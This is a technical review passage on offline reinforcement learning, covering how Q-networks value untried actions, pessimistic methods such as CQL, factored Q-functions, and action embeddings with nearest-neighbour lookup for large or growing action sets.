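*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) divides untried actions into those inside and those outside the *convex hull* of the recorded actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the records contain speeds from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.4 is untried but inside the hull, and data on both sides constrain its estimated value. A speed of 0.9 is outside the hull, where the network's estimates continue whatever trend they had at the edge.

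The researchers trained Q-networks on four standard datasets from simulated robots. The training targets used the value of the next action recorded in the data instead of the maximum value over all actions, so overestimates could not feed back through the maximum. The researchers then found the highest-valued action in each state and measured its norm (its length as a vector) as a share of the largest possible norm.

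| Dataset | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions with layer normalization | Actions in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| pen-cloned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The highest-valued actions were almost always at the limit of what the robot could do, even though the data mostly contained milder ones. *Layer normalization*, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, made practically no difference to this pattern. Yue and colleagues had found that it makes the kernel peak at the training point and fade with distance, and prevents the values from exploding. Apparently a network can have stable values and still rank an extreme, untried action first.

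The norms show where the highest-valued actions are, but not how well they perform. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of steering a policy towards higher Q-values. The method that reached the highest Q-values produced the actions furthest from the dataset, and these actions did not perform well.

The 2025 study also tested extrapolation with a toy regression whose answer was known. A network learned the function $y = c\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ from points within 0.5 of the origin, and the researchers examined its predictions over the square from −1 to 1. Predictions outside the disc of data were very high without layer normalization and lower with it, though still above those inside. Raising the scale $c$ from 1 to 100 while keeping the normalization lowered them further relative to the data. Larger outputs force the network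 to distinguish inputs more finely, and the kernel between a point at the edge of the disc and the region outside was smaller at the larger scale.

In a Q-function, $c$ corresponds to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes how the network ranks untried actions, even though the best actions stay the same. The researchers' explanation assumes positive values. The network's outputs start near zero, and training raises them for actions in the data but raises them less for actions where the kernel is smaller. In a task where all returns are negative, an action whose value stayed near zero would rank first.

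The paper calls the high predictions catastrophic overestimation. But the function continues to rise outside the disc, reaching 2.8 times the highest value in the data at the corners of the square, so low predictions there are cautious but wrong. The paper argues that a network cannot infer the trend beyond its data, so offline learning should rank every action outside the hull below the best action inside it. That rule is sensible for an agent that cannot test its guesses, but it does not estimate the values of the actions outside the hull.

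The PARS algorithm combines normalization and scaled rewards with a penalty on impossible actions, such as a motor command 100 or 1,000 times over the limit. The penalty pulls the values of these actions towards the lowest possible return. This bends the curve of estimated values downwards beyond the data, while leaving the values of possible actions mostly unchanged. On eight maze datasets with a four-legged robot, PARS averaged 81.6, compared with 60.6 for the best of ten earlier methods.

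### Networks that fall back on an average

Other experiments found almost the reverse of linear growth. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions tended towards a constant, and it was close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input:

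$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $y_i$ are the correct answers. For squared error, the usual loss for Q-functions, this constant is the average answer in the training data. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, the fixed values it adds at each layer, which together produce roughly the best constant guess.

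In one experiment, an agent chose actions using a network that predicted the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes or declining to answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −4 and declining 0, and the average reward for naming a given class was −3.5. As the images got noisier, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so the agent declined more often. It became cautious because declining had the highest average reward, and a different reward scheme could have made it reckless.

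In this experiment, the images were unfamiliar but the actions were familiar. Suppose a Q-network that takes descriptions as input reverted completely to the average value in its training data, say 4, for an unfamiliar action such as the lift. At the entrance, where the ramp is worth 5, the robot would choose the ramp. In a cellar where the known exits are worth 1 and 2, it would take the lift. The choice would still depend on how good the alternatives are, not on how good the lift is. An output that was never trained would have no average to revert to.

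According to Rocha and colleagues, networks extrapolate linearly if they have few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalization. Their outputs tend towards a constant if they have many inputs, as with images, if normalization layers limit their internal signals, or if a softmax limits their output. The Q-networks in Yue and colleagues' experiments had the features that lead to linear extrapolation, while Kang and colleagues mostly used large image networks.

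The division fits both sets of results, but it doesn't settle what happens in between. The normalized Q-networks in the 2025 study should be bounded, but their highest-valued actions were still at the edge of the range. A bounded value can be higher than every value in the data. A softmax offers no more protection, because a new action's probability may still come close to 1. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to reversion. One network's estimates of age from photographs moved towards the average when the images were blurred and away from it when they were speckled, perhaps because the network treated the speckles as wrinkles. They left the study of Q-learning to future work.

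Rocha and colleagues add that a network extrapolates correctly if it can represent the true function exactly and the data cover all of the function's bends. A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ around zero continues it almost perfectly. The robot's estimate for full speed would be right if value rose linearly with speed, but the records of slower trips aren't enough to tell whether it does.

### Keeping to the data and pessimism

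Extrapolated values are unreliable, so designers usually prevent the agent from acting on them. *SMAC* (2026) lists three common approaches: training the policy to stay close to the data, keeping untried actions out of the targets, and lowering the value estimates, which is called *pessimism*.

Fujimoto and colleagues took the first approach with BCQ. One network generates actions like those in the data for the current state, a second adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. BEAR, by Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, restricts the policy only to the support of the data. If earlier robots took the ramp and the stairs equally often, a policy that has to resemble them would take the stairs half the time, but BEAR allows it to take the ramp every time. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, BCQ did well on data from experts, and BEAR did better on data from weaker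 policies.

Both methods rule out the lift in principle. Its Q-value could be 100 or −100 without changing the robot's behavior, so a designer who adds an action to such an agent also has to change the constraint.

The best-known pessimistic method is *conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Its main version minimizes

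$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The last term is ordinary Q-learning with target $y$. The first term is a penalty with strength $\alpha$, where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is each action's frequency in the data. The penalty pushes each action's value down in proportion to its softmax probability and up in proportion to its frequency in the data.

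When values are stored in a table, the push on the lift's value is always downwards because the lift's share of the data is zero. With the ramp at 5 and the stairs at 3, the push is strong while the lift's value is 10 and weak once it is near 0, but nothing opposes it. The data limit how far the values of the ramp and the stairs move. If the ramp makes up 80% of the records and $\alpha$ is 1, those values settle at about 4.9 and 3.2 while the lift's value keeps falling.

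CQL's penalty would lower its estimate for the lift in the same way whether the lift was worth 8 or −2, so a low estimate for an untried action is not evidence that the action is bad. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, CQL's estimates favor the actions in the data over those the penalty targets by more than the true values do. They also prove that CQL does not overestimate the policy's value. For simplicity, their proofs assume that every action has some probability of appearing in the data, so they do not cover an action that nobody could take when the data were collected.

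The results below are normalized so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The random-expert datasets mix experience from both.

| Dataset | Imitating the data | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-expert | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| hopper-random-expert | 10.1 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| walker2d-random-expert | 0.7 | 1.9 | 91.1 |
| halfcheetah-random-expert | 1.3 | 24.6 | 92.5 |
| antmaze-medium-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |

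CQL had no advantage on data from an expert alone, but it did far better than other methods on mixed data. On the Atari game Q\*bert, with 1% of the usual data, it scored 14,012 while two standard methods scored under 400. These returns are high because the data contained good actions for CQL to find, so they don't measure how much an agent loses when the best action is missing.

Pessimism can also hurt performance when good actions are available. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's performance fell on two tasks as the share of random data grew, although the data also got worse. With neural networks, the penalty doesn't always keep value estimates from diverging. When Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the data, the values diverged under every method they tested, including the conservative ones. Layer normalization then raised CQL's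 total score over nine tasks from about 50 to 300.

Some newer methods apply the penalty more selectively. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two Q-networks and subtract half the difference between their estimates from the average. If the networks give the lift 9 and 3, its value drops from 6 to 3. If they give the ramp 5.1 and 4.9, its value drops from 5 to 4.9, so the ramp wins. An untried action can still keep a high value if the two networks agree. Rashid and colleagues found that ten networks disagreed widely away from their data, but Rocha and colleagues report a case in which groups of networks gave wrong estimates with high confidence for inputs far from their training data. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is accurate.

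*Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate beneficial untried actions from harmful ones, so that only the harmful ones lose value. Across 10,000 states, the actions it classed as beneficial had clearly higher Q-values. But these values came from the learned Q-function, so the comparison shows only that the method ranks these actions highly, not that they are better.

### New combinations of familiar parts

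Sometimes an untried action consists of parts the agent has used before. A robot arm with $N$ joints, each of which can move up, move down or stay still, has $3^N$ possible actions, and no dataset will contain them all. Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024), in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces*, use a *factored* Q-function, which gives each part a separate score and averages them:

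$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i(s,a_i)$$

The network then has to learn $3N$ scores per state instead of $3^N$. With ten joints, that is 30 instead of 59,049.

Suppose earlier delivery robots took the ramp slowly, for a return of 4, the ramp fast, for 6, and the stairs slowly, for 2. None of them took the stairs fast. In a factored Q-function, going faster adds 2 points on any route, so taking the stairs fast is worth 2 + 2 = 4. Unlike the lift's value in a table, this number depends only on the data and not on the starting weights, provided that the effects of route and speed really do add up. If robots fall when they take the stairs fast, the true value may be −5, which the records would not show because they include no fast trips on the stairs.

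Beeson and colleagues argue that factoring also reduces overestimation, because more of what the maximum compares has appeared in the data. In their example, an action has three parts with two settings each, so two recorded actions can cover many of the six settings even though most of the eight combinations are missing. But data that include every setting may not settle the values of untried combinations. If the records contain only "up, up, up", worth 6, and "down, down, down", worth 0, any of the three parts could account for the difference. The values of the other six combinations then depend on the network's starting weights and training, as they would for any untried action. Factoring doesn't help with a setting that appears in no recorded action, such as the lift as a third route.

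The evidence for factored Q-functions comes partly from medicine, where a treatment is often a combination of doses. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) found that factored Q-functions beat ordinary ones when data were limited, even when the doses' effects did not add up perfectly. *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derived conditions under which such a decomposition is unbiased, and its method learned more from the same amount of data in an offline sepsis task. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from new combinations, since a factored Q-function also pools data on familiar ones.

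*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) applies the method to ventilator settings, using a Q-function that adds up scores for the individual settings. The policy cannot use these scores to invent treatments because it may choose only combinations that appear in the patient records, which still leaves 1,870 options.

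## Action embeddings and nearest-neighbour lookup in very large action sets

Factored Q-functions suit large action sets built from a few shared parts, but a shop's catalogue may contain millions of items with no such parts. A policy can still treat similar items alike if each has an action embedding. The network outputs a point in the embedding space instead of a score for each item, and a search finds the real actions closest to that point. Engineers can add an action by adding one vector to a list, without changing the network, but whether the policy takes that action depends largely on where they put the vector.

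### Why one output per action fails

A network with 100 units in its last hidden layer needs 100 million weights in the output layer alone to handle a million actions. Lack of experience is a bigger problem, because an agent that takes a million steps among a million actions tries each about once on average. Many outputs therefore stay close to their starting values, and the policy treats many permitted actions much as it would treat locked ones.

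*Breaking the Grid* notes that policy gradient training also becomes noisier as the number of actions grows, when the policy spreads its probability over all of them. In its tests in a maze with 625 actions, a policy with one output per action reached a median reward of 1.0, compared with 9.75 for the best method.

A Q-function that takes the action's vector as an input doesn't need a separate output for each action. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* that it can also estimate values for actions it has never seen. But a greedy agent has to run the network once for every action before each decision. With 13,138 actions, this slowed training to about 1.5 steps per second.

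### A point, a lookup and a critic

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues designed an architecture called Wolpertinger that chooses an action in three steps:

1. A network called the actor reads the state and outputs a point, the *proto-action* $\hat a = f_\theta(s)$. It usually matches no real action.
2. A lookup $g_k(\hat a)$ returns the $k$ real actions whose vectors are closest to this point.
3. A second network, the critic, estimates a Q-value for each of these candidates, and the agent takes the highest:

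$$a = \arg\max_{a_j \in g_k(\hat a)} Q(s,a_j)$$

The critic has no influence on the final choice when $k = 1$, and the policy becomes an ordinary greedy one, unaffected by the actor, when $k$ equals the number of actions.

An exact lookup compares the proto-action with every action, but computing a distance takes much less computation than running a network. An approximate lookup can search a tree of vectors in time that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so doubling the action set adds only about one search step. On a task with 1,048,576 actions, the agent trained at 4.8 steps per second with an exact lookup and $k = 1$, at 125 with a fast approximate lookup, and at 0.1 when the critic evaluated every action. However, on a recommendation task, the fast setting found the right neighbour only 70% of the time, so it might also miss a new action right next to the proto-action.

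Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained both networks with DDPG. The critic learns from the actions the agent really took, while the actor shifts its point in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_{\hat a} Q(s,\hat a)\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)\big]$$

The slope in this formula is the critic's slope at the proto-action, where there is usually no real action and so no data.

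A simple model shows how much a larger $k$ helps. Suppose each neighbour has a probability $p$ of being a bad action, worth $c$ less than the value at the proto-action, and the others have values spread evenly within $b$ of it. On average, the best of $k$ neighbours then falls short of the highest possible value by

$$p^k(c-b) + \frac{2b}{k+1}\cdot\frac{1-p^{k+1}}{1-p}.$$

With $p = 0.2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 5$, the shortfall is 2.0 for one neighbour, 0.23 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. These figures are for a critic whose value estimates are exact. A learned critic makes errors, and increasing $k$ also adds more overrated actions to the candidates.

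In one of the three kinds of task tested, the agent balanced a pole on a cart by choosing among a million levels of force, and $k = 1$ was enough to learn a good policy. In another, it crossed a 50×50 grid with puddles by choosing plans of 20 moves, each either right or down, which gives the 1,048,576 actions above. Again $k = 1$ came close to the best possible policy, probably because many plans are about equally good.

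The recommendation tasks had 49, 835 and 13,138 items and used data from a real service. Some items were good in many states, while some states required an item that was rarely useful elsewhere. With 13,138 items, the agent with $k = 1$ failed to learn. Considering 5% or 10% of the items worked about as well as considering all of them. The agents' random exploration drew on a set of items the simulator had marked as likely to be good. In the larger tasks, agents that explored uniformly instead typically reached half the performance.

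In all three tasks, the action set stayed the same from training to testing. The results therefore show that lookup works with many actions, but they don't show how it handles actions added after training.

### What happens when an action is added

Suppose the engineers describe each of the delivery robot's routes by the width of its passage, scaled so that the stairs are at 0 and the ramp is at 1. At the entrance, the actor outputs 0.6. With $k = 1$, the robot takes the ramp, which is 0.4 away, rather than the stairs, which are 0.6 away. The engineers then add the lift at 0.7. It is only 0.1 away, so the robot takes it every time. No part of the policy has estimated the lift's value, so the robot would take it whether its true value was 8 or −2.

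A new action anywhere between the stairs and the ramp becomes the nearest neighbour for half of the range between them. The lift at 0.7 is selected for every proto-action from 0.35 to 0.85. In a crowded catalogue the neighbours are closer together, so a new item covers a much smaller range. A lift at 3 would be selected only for proto-actions above 2. If the actor never outputs a value that high, the robot never takes the lift, even if it is the best route.

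With $k = 2$, the candidates are the lift and the ramp, and the robot takes the one the critic scores higher. The critic's training data contain values of 3 at position 0 and 5 at position 1, but none at 0.7, the lift's position. A straight line between the two known values gives the lift 4.4, so the robot takes the ramp. A curve that fits both values equally well might give the lift 5.2, and the robot would then take the lift.

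The critic is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the actor learned from the same estimates. DDPG adjusts the proto-action to raise the critic's estimate, so if the actor has settled at 0.6, the critic's curve probably has a peak there. A straight line would have pushed the actor to 1. A lift placed close to that peak may get a high estimate only because the critic overrates the empty space around it. The peak could also be lower than others on the curve. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, found that actors trained this way get stuck on low peaks, and that lookup makes this worse by creating local peaks at the real actions. They address this by training several actors in turn, each on a version of the Q-function that flattens everything below the best value found so far.

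Other designs train the actor by policy gradient and treat the lookup as part of the environment. Every proto-action above 0.5 leads to the ramp and earns the same return. Training discourages points so close to 0.5 that random exploration would sometimes lead to the stairs, but it doesn't otherwise determine where above 0.5 the actor settles. An actor at 0.6 and one at 0.9 behave identically until the lift is added at 0.7. The actor at 0.6 then switches to the lift, while the other stays with the ramp.

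New actions can also displace old ones from the lookup results. If two lifts open at 0.65 and 0.7 and $k$ is still 2, the lookup returns both lifts and excludes the ramp. The robot then takes a lift even if the critic would rate the ramp higher than both.

### Where embeddings come from

In the pole-balancing and grid tasks, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used features that came with the actions, such as the force on the cart or the sequence of moves in a plan. Features like these can be used to place an action in the embedding space before anyone has taken it, but a feature may not indicate what the action does. For example, engineers can measure a new lift's width before anyone rides it, but the width doesn't indicate whether the lift goes to the upper floor or the basement.

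Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, instead derive the vectors from what the actions do. A model sees a state $S$ and the state $S'$ that followed, and has to work out which action $A$ came between them. It first compresses the two states into a short vector and then predicts the action from that vector alone. Training minimizes

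$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \hat P(A \mid S, S')\big],$$

which is small when the model gives the correct action a high probability. Actions that cause similar changes end up with similar vectors. The policy then has two parts: an internal policy that picks a vector for the current state, and a learned map that turns the vector into an action. When one action turns out well, the internal policy moves towards its vector, which also makes similar actions more likely.

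Chandak and colleagues report that the learned vectors help an agent generalize over large action sets, because it can infer the outcomes of actions similar to ones it has already taken. In the *Breaking the Grid* tests, however, the method's median reward was about 0 in the maze with 625 actions, while the policy with one output per action reached 1.0.

Under this method, a lift to the upper floor would get a vector close to the ramp's, but a lift to the basement would not. This is an advantage over width, but the model needs examples of the state changes the lift causes, so someone has to ride it first. That doesn't have to be the policy being trained. In the version that *Breaking the Grid* used for comparison, the model learned from up to 600,000 steps by a random policy before the main training began. Technicians' test rides could therefore provide the data to assign a vector to a lift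 that was locked for the robot throughout its training, though the map would still have to be updated to include the lift. LAICA, a related algorithm for growing action sets, does this through further training.

Action embeddings can also be learned from demonstrations. *The Natural Language of Actions* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2019) introduced Act2Vec, which learns an action's vector from the contexts in which demonstrators used it. If an action appears in no demonstration, Act2Vec has no contexts from which to learn its vector.

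A network can also compute an action's vector from the action's surroundings. Terranova, Cabellos-Aparicio and colleagues (2026) did this in *Projecting Latent RL Actions* for problems on graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. Their encoder network learns to summarize each node's features and neighbourhood in a vector from which a second network can reconstruct them. The encoder can then compute vectors for the nodes of an unfamiliar graph before any agent has acted there.

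### Lookup on unfamiliar graphs

Jain, Szot and Lim had already tried a form of lookup on unseen tools, and Terranova and colleagues tested it on graphs that the agents had not trained on. Every action in such a graph is new, so the test doesn't compare new actions with familiar ones. The table shows scores after training on a varied fifth of the graphs. A score of 0 is roughly the worst solution that a long heuristic search found, and 1 is roughly the best. The lookup used $k = 1$. One comparison method used a Q-function to score every valid action. The other had one output per action and a mask, and its only input was a summary of the whole graph.

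| Task | Lookup | Scoring every action | One output per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour of all cities | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Splitting a graph to cut the most links | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Assigning virtual machines to computers | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Fewest nodes that touch every link | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The policy in the last column receives only a summary of the whole graph, so it cannot match outputs to nodes and has almost no information about the actions beyond what the mask reveals. It still scored 0.90 on cutting links and 0.72 on assigning machines, so lookup's high scores on these tasks are little evidence of how well it ranked the new actions. Lookup's 0.71 on the tour problem is better evidence, since the summary-only policy scored only 0.50 there, but scoring every action did much better.

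Terranova and colleagues write that lookup was best or tied for best on every task except the tour problem. For the task in the last row, this is true only when the agents were trained on small graphs, in which case lookup scored 0.70. It scored 0.01 after training on medium graphs and 0.03 after training on large ones. So the same method, with vectors from the same kind of encoder, can succeed or fail on new actions depending on the training graphs.

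Lookup was clearly faster. When the agents assigned virtual machines, the time per decision grew roughly as the graph's size to the power of 1.8 if the Q-function scored every action, and to the power of 0.2 with lookup.

### Action sets too large to list

A lookup needs a list of all actions, and some sets are too large to store. If a warehouse orders between 0 and 66 units of each of 40 products, it has about $10^{73}$ possible orders.

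In *Dynamic Neighborhood Construction for Structured Large Discrete Action Spaces*, Akkerman, Luy and colleagues (2023) generate neighbours as needed. They round the proto-action to a real action and change one coordinate at a time, for example by ordering one more or one fewer unit of a single product. With 20 products, this gives 40 neighbours, while letting any number of coordinates change at once would give about 3.5 billion. The critic scores the neighbours. The search then moves on from the best one, but occasionally accepts a worse action to avoid getting stuck.

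The method relies on nearby actions having similar values, which Akkerman and colleagues express as

$$|Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')| \le L\,\lVert a-a'\rVert_2.$$

They prove that a suitable constant $L$ always exists for a finite neighbourhood, so the condition alone rules nothing out. It is informative only when $L$ is small. If the ramp at 1 is worth 5 and a basement lift at 0.7 is worth −2, $L$ has to be at least about 23, and the lift's closeness to the ramp is almost no help in predicting its value.

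In the experiments, nearest-neighbour lookup and the new method both learned good policies in sets of up to a billion actions. They did about equally well in a maze with a trap that sent the agent back to the start. Lookup ran out of memory on larger sets, while the new method still worked with $10^{73}$ actions.

*Breaking the Grid* introduced *distance-guided reinforcement learning* in February 2026. It draws random candidates from a box around the proto-action, changing all coordinates at once and favouring values close to the proto-action, and the critic picks the best candidate. To train the actor, it generates more candidates $a_i$, rounds them to real actions and averages them with weights that depend on their Q-values:

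$$\bar a = \sum_i a_i\, \frac{e^{Q(s,a_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{Q(s,a_j)/\tau}}$$

The actor then moves its point towards $\bar a$. Unlike in DDPG, the critic only evaluates real actions, so its estimates for empty space can't pull the actor there. But the average can still be in empty space. If the stairs and the ramp were equally good, the average would be 0.5, and a lift added there would be the nearest action.

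The table gives the best reward reached in training, taken as the median over ten runs. In the maze, the agent picks several actuators that each push it in one direction. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.05 per step. In the shuffled mazes, the actuators are numbered in random order. The film recommender suggests either one film or ten at a time.

| Task | Number of actions | Nearest-neighbour lookup | Neighbourhood construction | Distance-guided |
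|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, actuators in order | 625 | 8.91 | 9.75 | 9.67 |
| Maze, shuffled | 625 | 8.69 | 9.70 | 9.56 |
| Maze, shuffled | about 2×10¹² | too large | 5.59 | 9.29 |
| Recommender, one film | 343 | 445 | 1,524 | 2,007 |
| Recommender, ten films | about 2×10²⁵ | too large | 784 | 1,942 |

The methods differ in how they train the actor and how they search, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the search. The training rule alone doesn't explain the gap, because training lookup with the distance-guided rule lowered its result in the small shuffled maze from 8.69 to 5.54. Lookup is still faster when the list of actions fits in memory. With 3,125 actions, it took 1.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.3 for the distance-guided method and 12.8 for neighbourhood construction.

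Drawing candidates at random makes them less likely to include a particular new action. In the larger mazes, an action consists of ten choices and the agent draws 20 candidates. If a new combination differs from the proto-action by one step in each choice, the chance that any of the 20 matches it is about 6 in a million. During training, the actor's output can move towards a good combination over many updates, but the policy stops changing once training ends.

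### When distance does not track usefulness

Lookup did worst on the film recommender, where it earned 445 points, about half the 876 earned by a policy with one output per film. Each action was a film's number in a list, and distances between those numbers have no meaning. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had anticipated a milder form of this problem, in which a bad action has a vector close to those of good ones, and had the critic choose among $k$ candidates to deal with it. In the recommender, a choice among 50 candidates was not enough to solve the problem.

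The distance-guided method did well on the same meaningless numbering, presumably because the actor and critic learned during training where the good films were in the list. That knowledge is useless for a film added later, because the film's number depends on where someone inserts it and the critic would estimate its value from unrelated neighbours.

*Breaking the Grid* also tested trained agents in the small maze after adding actuators, without retraining. An agent that never reaches the goal scores −4.95.

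| Actuators added | Distance-guided, in order | Neighbourhood construction, in order | Both methods, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.58 | 9.57 | 9.50 |
| 2 | 8.28 | −4.45 | −4.95 |
| 4 | −4.48 | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| 8 | −4.95 | −4.95 | −4.95 |

The agents may have failed because of how the options are numbered, rather than because they misjudged the new actuators. The original maze has five options: doing nothing, and pushing in one of four directions 90 degrees apart. The software stretches the actor's output to cover however many options there are. If the maze also spaces its directions evenly again after an addition, as its description implies, the same output points 30 degrees away from its old direction with two more actuators, 45 degrees away with four more, and 60 degrees away with eight more. An agent might still reach the goal when it is 30 degrees off course but not when it is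 45 degrees off, which matches the results for the distance-guided method. This doesn't explain why neighbourhood construction failed with only two additions.

On this reading, the agents failed because the additions changed the meaning of their old choices, whatever the value of the new actuators. An embedding that recorded each actuator's angle would have avoided this, because adding an actuator would not change the vectors of the existing ones.

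## Policies that score new actions from observations of what they do

A vector that describes what an action does, such as the direction in which an actuator pushes, keeps its meaning when engineers add other actions. Jain and colleagues built their 2020 policy on such vectors. One network turns recordings of an action into a vector, and another learns which vectors are useful in which states. The policy scores every available action directly instead of outputting a point and looking up the nearest action.

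### Turning recordings into a vector

The main test was CREATE, a physics puzzle in which an agent places tools such as ramps, fans and cannons to steer a ball to a goal. To capture what a tool does, the researchers launched a test ball at it with many different positions, angles and speeds, and recorded 1,024 short paths. A cannon, for example, catches the ball and fires it in a fixed direction.

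An encoder network reads all the recordings of one tool, averages what it extracts from them and outputs a single vector $c$ of 128 numbers. A decoder then tries to reconstruct each recording $o$ from $c$ and a second vector $z$, which holds the details of that one recording. For a tool with $n$ recordings, training maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\log p(o_j \mid c, z_j) - K_j\big] - K_c,$$

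added up over all tools. The logarithm is high when the reconstruction of recording $o_j$ is accurate. The penalties $K_j$ and $K_c$ grow as $z_j$ and $c$ stray from their prior distributions, which limits how much detail these vectors can carry. Because all 1,024 reconstructions share the same $c$, it comes to hold what the recordings have in common. A simpler encoder that processed each recording separately and then averaged the vectors kept the classes of tool less distinct. Policies that used it did worse both in training and with new actions.

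The encoder trains without any reward, so the vector $c$ describes a tool's behaviour in general, not its use in a particular puzzle. A tool added later gets its vector from the same encoder. This step worked well, since including the test tools in the encoder's training made a negligible difference to the policy's results. Encoding videos worked about as well as encoding the ball's coordinates.

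### Scoring the actions on offer

The policy combines each vector with the state and applies a softmax over the $k$ actions that happen to be available:

$$u_i = F(c_i,\, g(s)), \qquad \pi(a_i \mid s,\mathcal{A}) = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\exp(u_1)+\dots+\exp(u_k)}$$

The network $g$ summarizes the state, and $F$ outputs one logit $u_i$ for each action. Adding an action adds one term to the softmax denominator. The order of the actions doesn't matter, whereas shuffling the actuators made all the trained maze agents in *Breaking the Grid* fail. Jain and colleagues compare $F$ to a Q-function, but they train it with PPO, so its scores don't estimate returns.

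Even with a good encoder, the delivery robot may have learned to avoid either slow routes or steep ones, and which it learned can greatly change how it treats a new route. Suppose the encoder's vectors hold two numbers, minutes and steepness: 5 and 1 for the ramp, 7 and 3 for the stairs, and 2 and 10 for the lift. One policy sets each route's logit to minus its minutes, and another sets it to minus its steepness. Before the lift opens, both policies take the ramp 88% of the time. Once it opens, the first takes the lift 95% of the time and the second 0.01%.

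More varied training actions would distinguish between the rules. For example, an escalator that takes 4 minutes and has a steepness of 3 earns a return of 6, more than the ramp. Only the rule about minutes ranks the escalator first, so training with the escalator would favor that rule, which prefers the lift.

In CREATE, the agent must also choose where to place the tool. A separate network chooses the position from the state alone, so it would place a new tool where it would place any other. Giving this network the chosen tool as an input barely changed the success rate.

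### Keeping the policy from relying on favourites

Varied training actions help only if the policy tries them. An agent collects its own data, and once it finds a few good actions, it may use them so often that it learns little about the others. Jain and colleagues took three measures against this.

Each training episode offers only a random subset of the training actions. In CREATE, this means 50 out of roughly 1,050 tools, so any given tool is missing from about 95% of episodes and the policy has to manage without it. The researchers also add an entropy bonus to the reward:

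$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}[\pi_\theta(a|s,\mathcal{A})]\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, and its weight $\beta$ ranged from 0.005 in CREATE to 0.05 in a navigation task. Finally, they test the policy during training on a separate set of held-out actions and keep the version that does best. They also use these actions to tune $\beta$ and the subset size.

In every task, dropping the random subsets improved performance with training actions and worsened it with new ones. Agents without the entropy bonus usually did worse with both training and new actions because they explored less. But in a product recommender, the agent without the bonus did well in training by concentrating on certain products, then lost more of its performance when the products were new.

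### Four test environments

| Task | Actions | Information about each action | Actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with a wall of lava | 1,024 skills of five moves each | 1,024 runs on an empty grid | 50 |
| Recommending products | 10,000 products | A ready-made vector of 16 numbers | 500 |
| CREATE | 2,111 tools | 1,024 paths of a test ball | 50 |
| Stacking shapes into a tower | 810 shapes | 1,024 pictures | 20 |

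About half the actions in each environment were used for training, a quarter for choosing the best version of the policy, and a quarter for the final test, in which every action was new.

Jain and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives on six tasks, three of them CREATE puzzles, and it did best with new actions on all six. One alternative was the simpler encoder. Another was a lookup policy like the one Dulac-Arnold and colleagues introduced, and it did poorly even with its training actions. Jain and colleagues suggest that distance between vectors doesn't directly match usefulness for the task, so the policy has to learn to place its output where the right action is nearest.

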